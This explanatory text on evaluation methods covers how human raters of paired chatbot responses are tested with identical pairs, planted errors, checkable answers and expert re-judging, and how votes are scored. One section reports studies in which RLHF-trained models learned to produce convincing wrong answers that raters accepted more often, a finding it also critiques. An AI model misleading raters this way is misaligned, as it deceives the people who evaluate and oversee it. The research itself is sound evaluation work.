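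Identical pairs are better used to measure the whole group. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003), a study of more than 2,000 consumers, Jeon, Kim and colleagues argue that a test for a real preference should compare the votes with those that people cast when the samples are the same, instead of assuming that people without a preference will say so. The identicality norm is the expected share of people who name a winner between identical samples.

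Christensen and colleagues warn that an early test based on this norm gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. Suppose 100 raters judge identical pairs and another 100 judge the pair of interest. If the evaluator treats the tie rate from the identical pairs as exact, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate will have an actual rate of about 17%. The test has to allow for the uncertainty in both tie rates.

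### Readers can recognise identical texts

Readers can confirm that two texts are the same by comparing them word for word, which drinkers can't do with two juices. In their study of how similar people find chatbot responses, Qiu and colleagues hid two identical pairs among the 41 or 42 items that each of eight annotators judged. The annotators rated overall similarity, then rated meaning and form separately in a second round. Of their 48 ratings of the identical pairs, 46 were the top score of 5 and the other two were 4.

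This is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention. But their instructions were not to judge which response was better, so the ratings don't show how often they would have picked one. The precautions are still worth copying. Qiu and colleagues used responses that the annotator would not see elsewhere, took the two pairs from different prompts, and never put a control at the start or end of the list.

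A rater who notices that two texts are identical will call a tie, even if they usually pick a winner over very small differences. A high tie rate on identical texts therefore shows that raters compared them, but it doesn't show how large a difference they need before they pick a winner on an ordinary pair.

Even if raters don't notice that two texts are identical, they will probably call more ties than they would on two different responses of equal quality. Shared quirks reduce the noise in the comparison, as Bakshi and colleagues suggested for related models. If raters call a tie on 30% of ordinary equal pairs, halving the noise raises that to 56%. A higher tie rate on identical pairs than on an ordinary pair is therefore only weak evidence that the ordinary pair has split raters into two camps.

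As an additional control, the evaluator can rewrite a response with harmless changes, such as synonyms or a different order of examples, and ask an expert to confirm that the substance is unchanged. The tie rate on such pairs is a more realistic baseline, although some raters may prefer one wording.

Identical pairs are still the cleanest way to detect a preference for the left or right side. If the interface has no tie button and raters choose the left copy 60% of the time, the bias is about 0.25σ.

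Identical pairs do not measure raters' sensitivity, because a rater who presses "tie" on every pair would get a perfect score. In food testing, ASTM's technical standard for paired preference tests similarly notes that the method does not address whether people perceive two samples as different. To find out whether raters can see a difference in quality, the evaluator needs pairs in which one response is better than the other.

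### How to build a planted-error pair

Suppose a prompt asks how much £1,000 will be worth after three years at 5% compound interest. The correct response multiplies by 1.05 three times and gets £1,157.63. The evaluator copies it and plants an error, so that the copy adds £50 each year and gets £1,150.

If a later sentence in the copy still puts the interest at £157.63, the response contradicts itself and raters can spot the problem without understanding compound interest. The evaluator therefore needs to update everything in the response that depends on the error. Venkat and Anjali (2026) did this in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, where they planted errors in answers to questions about databases. When an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new result.

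Someone else should then check that the planted error is real. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used two language models to insert errors that would undermine the main claims of machine-learning papers. An automated check rejected fewer than 1% of the errors as invalid. People who examined a sample from the finished benchmark found that 6 of 59 insertions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 of 59 by GPT-5 were not errors. In these cases the model had, for example, restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that was already implicit in the paper.

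The way Xi and colleagues selected hard errors may have increased the share of invalid ones. They discarded errors that the model could find again in the altered paper, and a model is unlikely to find an error that isn't there. Invalid errors also lower the scores of good raters. If 10% of the planted errors are invalid and raters split evenly on those pairs, even perfect raters will choose the "correct" response only 95% of the time.

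The two responses should also match in length and style, which is difficult when the error is an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that eleven AI systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure. Deleting a sentence from one response also shortens it, so a rater who likes brevity might choose the flawed copy without noticing what is missing. The evaluator can fill the gap with a harmless sentence of similar length.

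Nearly identical texts also make planted errors too easy to find. The rater notices the one figure that changed and only has to decide which version is right. Two ordinary responses differ in dozens of places, so raters may overlook an error there that they would catch between near-copies.

To make the task more realistic, the evaluator can write the correct response in two different wordings, X and Y. Half the raters compare X with a flawed version of Y, and the other half compare Y with a flawed version of X. A preference for X's wording then helps the correct response in one group and hurts it in the other, so its effect largely cancels in the average. Near-copies are still useful as an easier test. If raters catch an error when comparing near-copies but miss it when the wordings differ, they know enough to recognise it but don't notice it in ordinary reading.

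### Scoring the votes

The evaluator should report the shares of votes for the correct response, for the flawed response and for a tie. If raters have to choose, these reduce to the share correct, which a standard formula converts into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Here d′ is the difference between the average impressions made by the correct and flawed responses, divided by the noise in a single impression. The √2 appears because comparing two responses combines the noise from both. Raters who guess have a d′ of 0 and are right half the time. Raters who are right 76% of the time have a d′ of about 1, and those who are right 92% of the time have a d′ of about 2.

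In the model of a vote, σ is the noise in the comparison, so d′ equals √2·s·Δ/σ when taste has no effect. Δ is not zero on a planted-error pair, so a d′ of zero means s is zero for that kind of error.

Suppose raters have a tie button, and 45% choose the correct response, 40% call a tie and 15% choose the flawed one. The score then depends on how the evaluator treats the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Share correct | d′ |
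|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 75% | 0.95 |
| Count each as half correct | 65% | 0.54 |
| Fit the threshold model | 68%, if raters had to choose | 0.64 |

Discarding ties makes raters look too perceptive, because it drops most of those who saw little or no difference. Counting a tie as half a correct vote makes them look less perceptive than they are, because some raters who called a tie were leaning toward the correct response. The threshold model allows for this by estimating the threshold, τ, along with the difference. In this example, τ is 0.58σ.

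Giving half credit for ties can produce a much lower estimate of sensitivity than a threshold model does. In the code study by Liu and colleagues, the developers chose the secure program on about 23% of security pairs and the vulnerable one on 3%, and called a tie on the rest. Half credit gives a d′ of 0.35, while the threshold model gives 0.77, with a very high tie threshold of 1.29σ. Developers with that threshold would call a tie on about 80% of equally secure pairs. They called a tie on 74% of the pairs that did differ, so their tie rate alone would have been weak evidence that they could tell secure programs from vulnerable ones.

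The threshold model assumes that every rater gets a faint impression of the error. But raters may either spot a security hole or see nothing. If those who see nothing are equally likely to choose either program, the share who spotted the hole is the share who chose correctly minus the share who chose wrongly, or about 19% for the developers. An evaluator can report this figure next to d′ and ask raters who chose correctly what was wrong with the other response.

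Either score needs a fair number of votes. If 76 of 100 forced choices are correct, the true share could plausibly be from about 68% to 84%, which puts d′ between 0.65 and 1.43. Repeated votes on only two or three planted errors add less information than the same number of votes spread over many errors, because the result depends heavily on which errors the evaluator chose.

### Detection at different levels of severity

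Raters who catch a large error may miss a small one, so the evaluator can plant errors of several sizes and plot how often raters choose the correct response at each size. The table gives invented results for the compound-interest question when raters have no tie button.

| Figure in the flawed response | Error | Choose the correct response | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,157.36 | 27 pence | 52% | 0.07 |
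| £1,150.00 | £7.63 | 60% | 0.36 |
| £1,250.00 | £92.37 | 76% | 1.00 |
| £11,576.30 | About tenfold | 93% | 2.09 |

These raters would usually notice a misplaced decimal point, so their even split on an ordinary pair would be some evidence against an error that large, but very little evidence against an error of a few pounds. With the false-winner rate from identical pairs, the evaluator can also estimate how many ordinary ties hide a difference.

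A score that stays well below 100% even on the most obvious errors suggests inattention more than a lack of knowledge. If attentive raters never miss a tenfold error, a score of 93% implies that about 14% of raters are clicking at random, since half of the random clicks will be right by luck.

However, more severe errors are not always easier to notice. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can kill someone and still be easy to miss, while a spelling mistake is trivial and easy to see. If the evaluator mixes many kinds of error, the curve of detection rate against severity can be flat or fall. It is safer to draw a separate curve for each kind of error and to have people grade severity without knowing how often raters caught each error.

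### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

OpenAI tried planted errors on its paid contractors in 2024 (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had just found it in a code review. These explanations later served as references.

Other contractors then reviewed the altered code and wrote down the problems they found. They came from the pool that helped train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per item. Even so, ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

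After reading the contractors' reviews, McAleese and colleagues blamed the contractors' worse results mainly on the brevity of their reviews, then on gaps in knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then on the difficulty of the bugs. The selection of bugs doesn't explain the results, because McAleese and colleagues had asked for bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for AI critics.

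Expert reviewers of scientific papers have similar trouble. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which reviewers failed to detect major errors and still recommended acceptance.

If experienced programmers miss bugs when given 50 minutes to find them, a tie from someone who has glanced at two programs is poor evidence that both are correct. But the contractors had to find and describe a bug in a single program. In a side-by-side comparison, some of them might have preferred the correct program without being able to say exactly what was wrong with the other.

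#### What a reference bug did to agreement

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to compare reviews of the same code. The contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better when the code was an ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT response. They agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a reference explanation of it. They also agreed more on whether a review mentioned that bug than on broader questions, such as whether the review covered every serious problem.

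McAleese and colleagues took the low agreement as a sign of subjective differences between contractors. The rise in agreement once contractors knew where the bug was suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from being unable to tell which review was better. Knowing where the bug was would not change a contractor's preference for short reviews, but it would help one who could not tell which review had found the bug. If two raters each recognise the better review 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs. If the reference raises their accuracy to 90%, they agree on 82%.

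The comparison is imperfect because the code differed between the two conditions and the planted bugs were unusually severe. Raters could also infer from the explanation what they ought to reward, which could have led them to set their own tastes aside. A fairer test would give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups and show the reference to only one of them.

The study's programs were short, whereas today's coding agents work on whole repositories. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) already noted that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming more subtle and could be hard for human trainers to spot. In a later post about an AI code reviewer with access to the whole repository, OpenAI describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment.

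### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planted errors can be harder or easier to find than the errors that models make on their own. In the OpenAI study they were harder. McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural bugs that an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's code, and contractors wrote complete reviews more often for the natural bugs. But the sample left out natural bugs that everybody missed, and those matter most for interpreting a tie.

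Another part of the study suggests that many such errors existed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT responses that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors judged 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" responses substantially lower only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may have swayed some contractors. Still, two people working unaided can evidently miss the same error.

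Venkat and Anjali found the opposite pattern with automated checks. Their system grades its own answers about a database and withholds those with low grades. They planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in correct answers. The system withheld between 70% and 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself.

Even these figures overstate how well the system detects errors, because it also withheld many correct answers. It had withheld 33–42% of the planted-error answers before Venkat and Anjali altered them, so planting an error raised the rate by 37 to 65 percentage points. For natural errors, the system withheld 43.7% of wrong answers and 35.7% of correct ones, a gap of only eight points. The system's designers had built each check to catch a particular fault, and the planted errors were exactly those faults.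 An evaluator who plants only the mistakes that the raters' guidelines warn about can expect similarly inflated results.

How hard planted errors are to catch also depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes at creating them. Litvak's first set was so basic that AI models caught nearly everything. After several rounds of revision, with more deletions, the best system caught 71 of 100. Xi and colleagues filtered out the easy errors, which left only 7% of those written by GPT-5 and 39% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model then found 39.1% of the errors in the benchmark, even with ten guesses per paper. The detection rates of 71% and 39.1% depend on how the researchers chose their errors as much as on how well the models read.

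An evaluator can avoid some of this by using mistakes that models really made. If a test or an expert has found a mistake in a model's response, the evaluator can correct just that mistake and pair the original with the corrected copy. The vulnerable and repaired programs in the code study had this form. These pairs are as controlled as pairs with planted errors, but the method still leaves out mistakes that no test or expert has found.

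The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories and notes that the results should ideally be weighted by how often each kind occurs in real papers. Suppose raters miss 60% of invented facts and 10% of arithmetic slips. An evaluator who plants equal numbers of each will report that raters miss 35% of errors. If four out of five real errors are invented facts and the rest are arithmetic slips, raters miss 50% of real errors. The frequencies used as weights have to be established without relying on the same raters, who would undercount the kinds of errors they tend to miss.

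## Comparisons where the right answer can be checked

Raters may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make on their own. On tasks with checkable answers, the evaluator can use those natural mistakes instead. If two models answer the same maths problem and only one gets it right, the pair has a known winner.

### How the test works

The evaluator starts with prompts whose answers can be checked reliably, for example against a known number, software tests, a proof checker, or a trusted source. Several models answer each prompt in their usual style. The evaluator checks every response, keeps the pairs in which exactly one is right, and shows them to raters without revealing which one is right. Raters vote as they normally would, and the evaluator counts the votes for the right response, the votes for the wrong response, and the ties.

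Only pairs with exactly one right response qualify. Remeli and Hardt found in *Correct Looks Better* (2026) that these made up 26–37% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. The share shrinks as models improve. If two models each solve 70% of problems, independently of each other, exactly one succeeds on 42% of them, but if each solves 95%, that falls to 9.5%. Evaluating strong models therefore requires harder prompts, and raters may do worse on those than on everyday ones.

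The table shows what the threshold model predicts in four cases.

| Case | Right response | Tie | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters usually see which response is right | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Raters can't tell, and readily name a winner | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Raters can't tell, and are cautious | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Something misleads raters | 16% | 25% | 59% |

Raters who can't tell which response is right may call few ties or many, but they choose the right response no more often than the wrong one. Misled raters consistently prefer the wrong one, perhaps because it is longer, sounds more confident, or repeats a false belief that many of them hold. The tie rate is 25% both when raters usually recognize the right answer and when something misleads them, so the evaluator has to look at the gap between the shares of votes for the right and wrong responses. With 300 votes, that gap has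 a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

Right and wrong votes can also balance when raters usually see the right answer in half the pairs and are misled in the other half. In one such case, the totals are 37.5% right, 25% ties and 37.5% wrong. Collecting two votes on each pair can reveal this. With these totals, raters who can't tell the difference and vote independently would agree 34% of the time, while raters in the mixed case would agree 44% of the time. The extra agreement means that raters share a tendency, such as a liking for long answers, that has no overall connection with correctness.

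If right answers tend to be longer, raters who prefer longer answers will seem better at recognizing right ones. Suppose raters pick the right response 70% of the time when it is the longer one and 40% when it is the shorter. If the right response is longer in 80% of pairs, they score 64%, but if it were longer in half the pairs, they would score 55%. The evaluator should therefore report the two groups of pairs separately or give them equal weight.

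Length can have a large effect on votes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates the effect of length on the win rate at 21.4% in human votes on answers to research questions. But the voters also marked down responses whose citations did not match the reference list, which a reader can check on the page.

### How often people recognise a right answer

Recent studies mostly ask people to judge one response at a time. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave AI answers to competition-level maths problems to 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. Half of the 40 answers in the set were wrong. Students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments, so it could easily be chance.

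Pairs should be easier to judge than single answers, because the rater can compare a right answer with a wrong one. If the students were equally ready to accept and reject an answer, their accuracy on single answers would be Φ(d′/2), and 83.6% would correspond to a d′ of about 1.96. The forced-choice formula from the previous section then gives about 92% on pairs. The conversion is rough, because two full responses also differ in style.

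People did worse at checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, with web search allowed. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote on each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, so some of the errors are admitted uncertainty, which might become a tie in a pairwise vote. Visitors to Arena, who only have to say which response is better, will probably check less than these participants, who were told to check facts.

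In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues published *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which covers 416 raters and 3,957 items with reference answers. The researchers chose tasks that models often got wrong, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the raters were right 36.7% of the time.

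Showing raters candidate answers from Sonnet barely changed their overall accuracy, which was 61.7%, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell to 20.6%. Evaluators who want to measure what raters can notice on their own should therefore keep AI assistants out of the test, unless the raters normally use them.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a small fact-check of real conversations. Nine of the 12 responses with factual claims contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. Another saw what the model's accurate replies about COVID vaccines claimed but dismissed them as propaganda because of a false belief.

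### Wrong answers that persuade

Training a model on human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make its mistakes harder to catch, because the training rewards whatever raters approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's output before and after the training.

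In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
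|---|---|---|
| Reading, with training on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with training on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. Guessing in the reading task would give an error rate of about 50%, so a rate of 58.5% suggests that the arguments misled people. People accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, so they were not choosing at random, even though the 48.2% figure looks like the result of guessing. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy on right and wrong outputs separately.

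However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code that Wen and colleagues used and report serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the arguments during training, was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right without any way to check whether they were.

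Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer traded accuracy for reward. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests with people. The original judgments are still good evidence that a persuasive argument can lead people to a wrong answer, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces such arguments.

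Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues raised a related concern in *Nature* in 2024. Older models often avoided questions they could not answer, while larger and more heavily trained ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People frequently overlooked the errors on difficult questions.

Zhu and colleagues have since tested newer models, mostly with AI raters instead of people. Tulu 3.1, a small model, gave some wrong answers to school maths problems that fooled the AI raters when they saw only the answer. When the raters also saw the model's working, they caught 71.7% of these errors before preference training and 60.2% after it. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to make mistakes that were harder to catch, perhaps partly because their remaining mistakes were on harder questions. The AI raters agreed only moderately with the students (a kappa of about 0.5), so these rates may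 not apply to people.

### Arena's factuality audit

Arena has compared human votes with factual accuracy on a much larger scale. It launched a factuality ranking on 14 July 2026 (*Product Changelog*, 2026). In this ranking, a claim counts as factual if credible online sources support it.

Arena took a random sample of battles and extracted separate claims from each response, leaving out opinions, fiction and anything a web search could not verify. A system of AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using a set of verified annotations and averaged them for each response. The response with the higher average won the factual comparison, and a wider gap counted as a stronger win.

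| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles in the audit | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one response | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per response | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

False claims are common enough for many pairs to differ in accuracy. If each claim independently had an 87% chance of being true, about half of responses with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some responses, which would make the real share lower.

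Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' human-preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models voters liked best lost points when Arena gave factuality more weight. By default, the new ranking weights factuality at 25% and human votes at 75%. Arena points out that a refusal contains no errors but rarely wins votes, while a long response full of facts can look thorough and win despite some mistakes.

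The result is good evidence that a model's popularity with voters is a poor guide to how often its claims are true. It doesn't show that voters overlooked the false claims. They may have noticed an error but preferred the response for its clarity, and many prompts ask for advice or a story, where facts matter less. The correlation also compares models, not individual battles, so it could be weak if most models have similar factuality scores, even if voters usually vote against errors they notice.

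The average also ignores how important each claim is. Suppose someone asks when a composer was born. Response A gives the wrong year and four correct details about the composer's music, so 80% of its claims are true. Response B gives the right year and one incorrect detail, so it scores 50%. A wins the factual comparison even though only B answers the question correctly.

#### Errors by the checker

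Arena's checker is an AI system and will sometimes be wrong. Jain and colleagues built another AI fact-checker with web search, and it matched reference labels 87.7% of the time. It did better than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%.

Even a fairly accurate checker can give a misleading error rate when most claims are true. If a checker correctly labels 88% of true claims and 88% of false ones, it will label about 13% of claims false even when only 1% are. Arena's adjustment should prevent such a large error in the overall rate if the verified annotations resemble the claims in the audit. But individual verdicts can still be wrong, and a tie in a single battle may depend on one claim.

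#### What the audit could reveal about ties

Arena doesn't report how often voters tied an accurate response with an inaccurate one, although it has the votes and claim checks needed to work this out. The figure would need to be compared with the rate across all battles. Suppose one response is clearly more accurate in 30% of all battles. If the same is true of 30% of tied battles, a tie is no evidence that the responses are equally accurate. If it is true of only 10% of tied battles, voters are noticing many of the differences, or at least responding to something correlated with accuracy.

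### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key make good raters look less accurate than they are. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets only if at least 90% of the reference answers were accurate, which is a reasonable standard but still allows many errors. If the key names the wrong response in 10% of pairs and raters recognise the right one 90% of the time, their measured accuracy will be 82%, and half of their apparent mistakes will be errors in the key.

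The evaluator should recheck the key wherever most raters voted against it. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of pairs where raters agreed with the key, because correcting the disputed pairs alone can only raise the raters' score.

Software tests need the same scrutiny, especially if an AI wrote them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines test suites that four models wrote from a task description. Depending on the model, only 30–56% of the suites passed a correct program written by a person. Suites from Anthropic's Fable 5 did so most often (55.9%) but caught only 13% of wrong programs. An evaluator who used such tests to choose pairs would often label the wrong program as right.

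In research mathematics, a reliable answer key can take a lot of work. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two experts in the relevant field graded each of 39 AI solutions to ten research problems. One system solved a problem by a new route, so a grader who only compared its solution with the human one might have marked it wrong. The organisers sorted solutions into four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected, with minor and major revisions in between. To use such solutions in this test, an evaluator has to decide which grades count as right, or keep only pairs whose grades are far apart.

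### When both responses pass

Two responses can pass the same check and still differ in quality. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a study of AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes across three open-source projects, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

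METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some changes had poor code quality and others broke another part of the program. Some did not properly fix the problem, so the tests had missed errors in function as well as style. Valid changes rarely failed the tests. METR found such a failure for only one of 27 problems.

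If half of the passing changes are acceptable, and acceptability is independent within a pair, half of the pairs that tie on the tests will contain one acceptable change and one unacceptable one. But maintainers' verdicts are noisy. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. If the rejections were pure noise, two equally good changes would get opposite verdicts 44% of the time, so opposite verdicts from a single review of each change are weak evidence that one is better.

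The AI systems in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. They also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after feedback.

Results can also be close when voters can run the programs they compare. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that 41% of match-ups were nearly even on BigCodeArena, where voters can do this, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena. Lee suggests that voters also care about readability, efficiency and the interface, which a successful run doesn't settle. However, the two sites covered different models, and those on BigCodeArena may have been closer in ability.

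### Model judges and the human case

Remeli and Hardt report more encouraging results for pairwise comparison. They had AI judges compare answers to benchmark questions without the answer key, then ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model. On four of the five benchmarks, this ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy. On the fifth, SimpleQA, the weakest judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself, yet its votes put 80% of model pairs in the right order.

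Votes can rank two models correctly even if the judge is only slightly better than chance at spotting the right answer. Suppose model X is right on 80% of questions and model Y on 60%, independently of each other. When exactly one response is right, the judge picks it 55% of the time, and it guesses on all other pairs. X will still win 51% of the votes. By Lee's formula, about 26,000 votes would reliably put X ahead, but almost any single vote could have gone the other way. A developer with an accurate ranking could therefore still learn very little from one tied pair.

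Remeli and Hardt told the judges to choose the response they were more confident was correct, with no option to call a tie, whereas Arena asks its visitors which response is better overall. The researchers also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although close models matter most for learning what a tie means. An evaluator would have to give human raters the same pairs and the same question to learn whether their votes track accuracy in the same way.

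Even then, the results might not carry over to open-ended work. A rater who can check a sum may be unable to judge a business plan, where the mistake might be an assumption that no answer key covers. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether pairwise rankings reflect correctness on such tasks.

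## Having experts judge the same pairs

When a task has no answer key, an evaluator can ask experts to judge the same pairs. Experts should be more likely to notice differences that the first raters missed.

### How to run the test

The evaluator hides the models' names and the earlier votes, randomizes which response appears on the left, and gives each pair to at least two experts who work separately. The experts need the tools they would use at work, such as a search engine or the original documents, and enough time to check claims. They should explain each verdict so that someone else can check any error they report.

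Suppose raters split evenly on two answers about whether a tenant can end a lease early, and the evaluator sends both answers to two housing lawyers.

| What the lawyers do | Likely reason for the first split |
|---|---|
| Both prefer A, because B invents a notice period | The first raters failed to discriminate |
| Both check the law and call a tie | The answers may well be equally good |
| One prefers A for its plain wording, the other prefers B for covering rare exceptions, and both repeat their verdicts two weeks later | Taste, or different professional standards |

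Two experts can also agree on a winner by luck. If they see no difference and each votes for one side 35% of the time, the other side 35% and a tie 30%, they will pick the same winner 24.5% of the time. Three such experts will all pick the same winner 8.6% of the time, and four will do so 3% of the time. Luck matters less if the experts can point to an error that anyone can check, such as a wrong notice period. But if they go by their overall impression, two experts are too few to settle a single pair.

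With two experts per pair, an evaluator can still estimate roughly how many ties in a large set hide a difference. Suppose the two experts pick the same winner in 44% of the tied pairs. Experts who can see a large difference and vote 95/4/1 would pick the same winner about 90% of the time. The 44% would then be consistent with a set in which about 30% of the pairs differ greatly and the rest are equal. This estimate would change if the differences were smaller or if the experts called ties more or less readily. The evaluator can use the harmless rewrites described earlier to measure how readily the experts call ties.

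Experts usually have more knowledge, more time and better tools than the first raters. The evaluator can find out which of these made the difference by giving some of the first raters the same time and tools. If those raters also find the invented notice period, the developer needs to pay for longer sessions rather than for lawyers.

### Why some pairs should already have a clear winner

The evaluator should also give the experts some pairs where the first raters clearly agreed on a winner. Re-judging a tie can only confirm it or turn it into a win, so a set of only ties will nearly always make the first raters seem to have missed something. Experts who know that every pair was rated a tie may also hunt for trivial differences.

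Clear wins show whether the experts apply the same standard as the first raters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd majority on 78 of the 81 comments where the crowd had been unanimous (96.3%), but on only 28 of the 39 where it had split (71.8%). The high agreement on unanimous comments suggests the expert and the crowd shared a definition of hate speech, so the split comments were probably just harder. The researchers could not have ruled out a difference in definitions from the split comments alone.

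Experts and crowd workers sometimes disagree about chatbot responses even when the raters within each group agree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and on 14.4% (about 415 pairs) one group agreed on a tie while the other agreed on a winner.

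Jha doesn't report which group called those ties. Crowd workers who called a tie may have missed a difference, while experts who called one may have thought the difference that crowd workers voted on was unimportant. Across the full dataset, experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close, so an evaluator who re-judges only the close contests would miss much of this disagreement.

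### The 160-battle check on Chatbot Arena

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge 160 randomly chosen Arena battles, each between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, Berkeley graduate students, did not know which model had written which response. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

The last column of the table gives the agreement to expect if the two people's verdicts were unrelated but each person still chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did. This figure assumes every verdict is a win or a loss, and would be lower if some were ties.

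| Opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitor and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitor and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

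Chiang and colleagues took these rates as support for the quality of Arena's votes. They attributed the gap between visitor–expert and expert–expert agreement mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no single right answer.

However, GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents, and both visitors and experts chose it in 76–89% of battles. Two people who usually choose the same model will often agree, even if they never notice the same things. The check shows that visitors usually recognised a much stronger model, but it provides little evidence about close pairs, which are more common among today's leading models. It also didn't examine ties separately.

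The experts favoured GPT-4-Turbo more than the visitors did in all four comparisons, as the model of a vote predicts for raters with higher sensitivity. Surge AI reports disagreeing with 52% of 500 Arena votes but doesn't explain how it judged them. It also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human data labelling.

### Arena Expert changes the prompts too

In November 2025, Arena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking, using data from 1 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and 1545 on expert prompts, while Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and 1440. On Arena's scale, these scores mean that Grok would win about 51% of decisive votes between the two on general prompts, and Opus would win about 65% on expert prompts.

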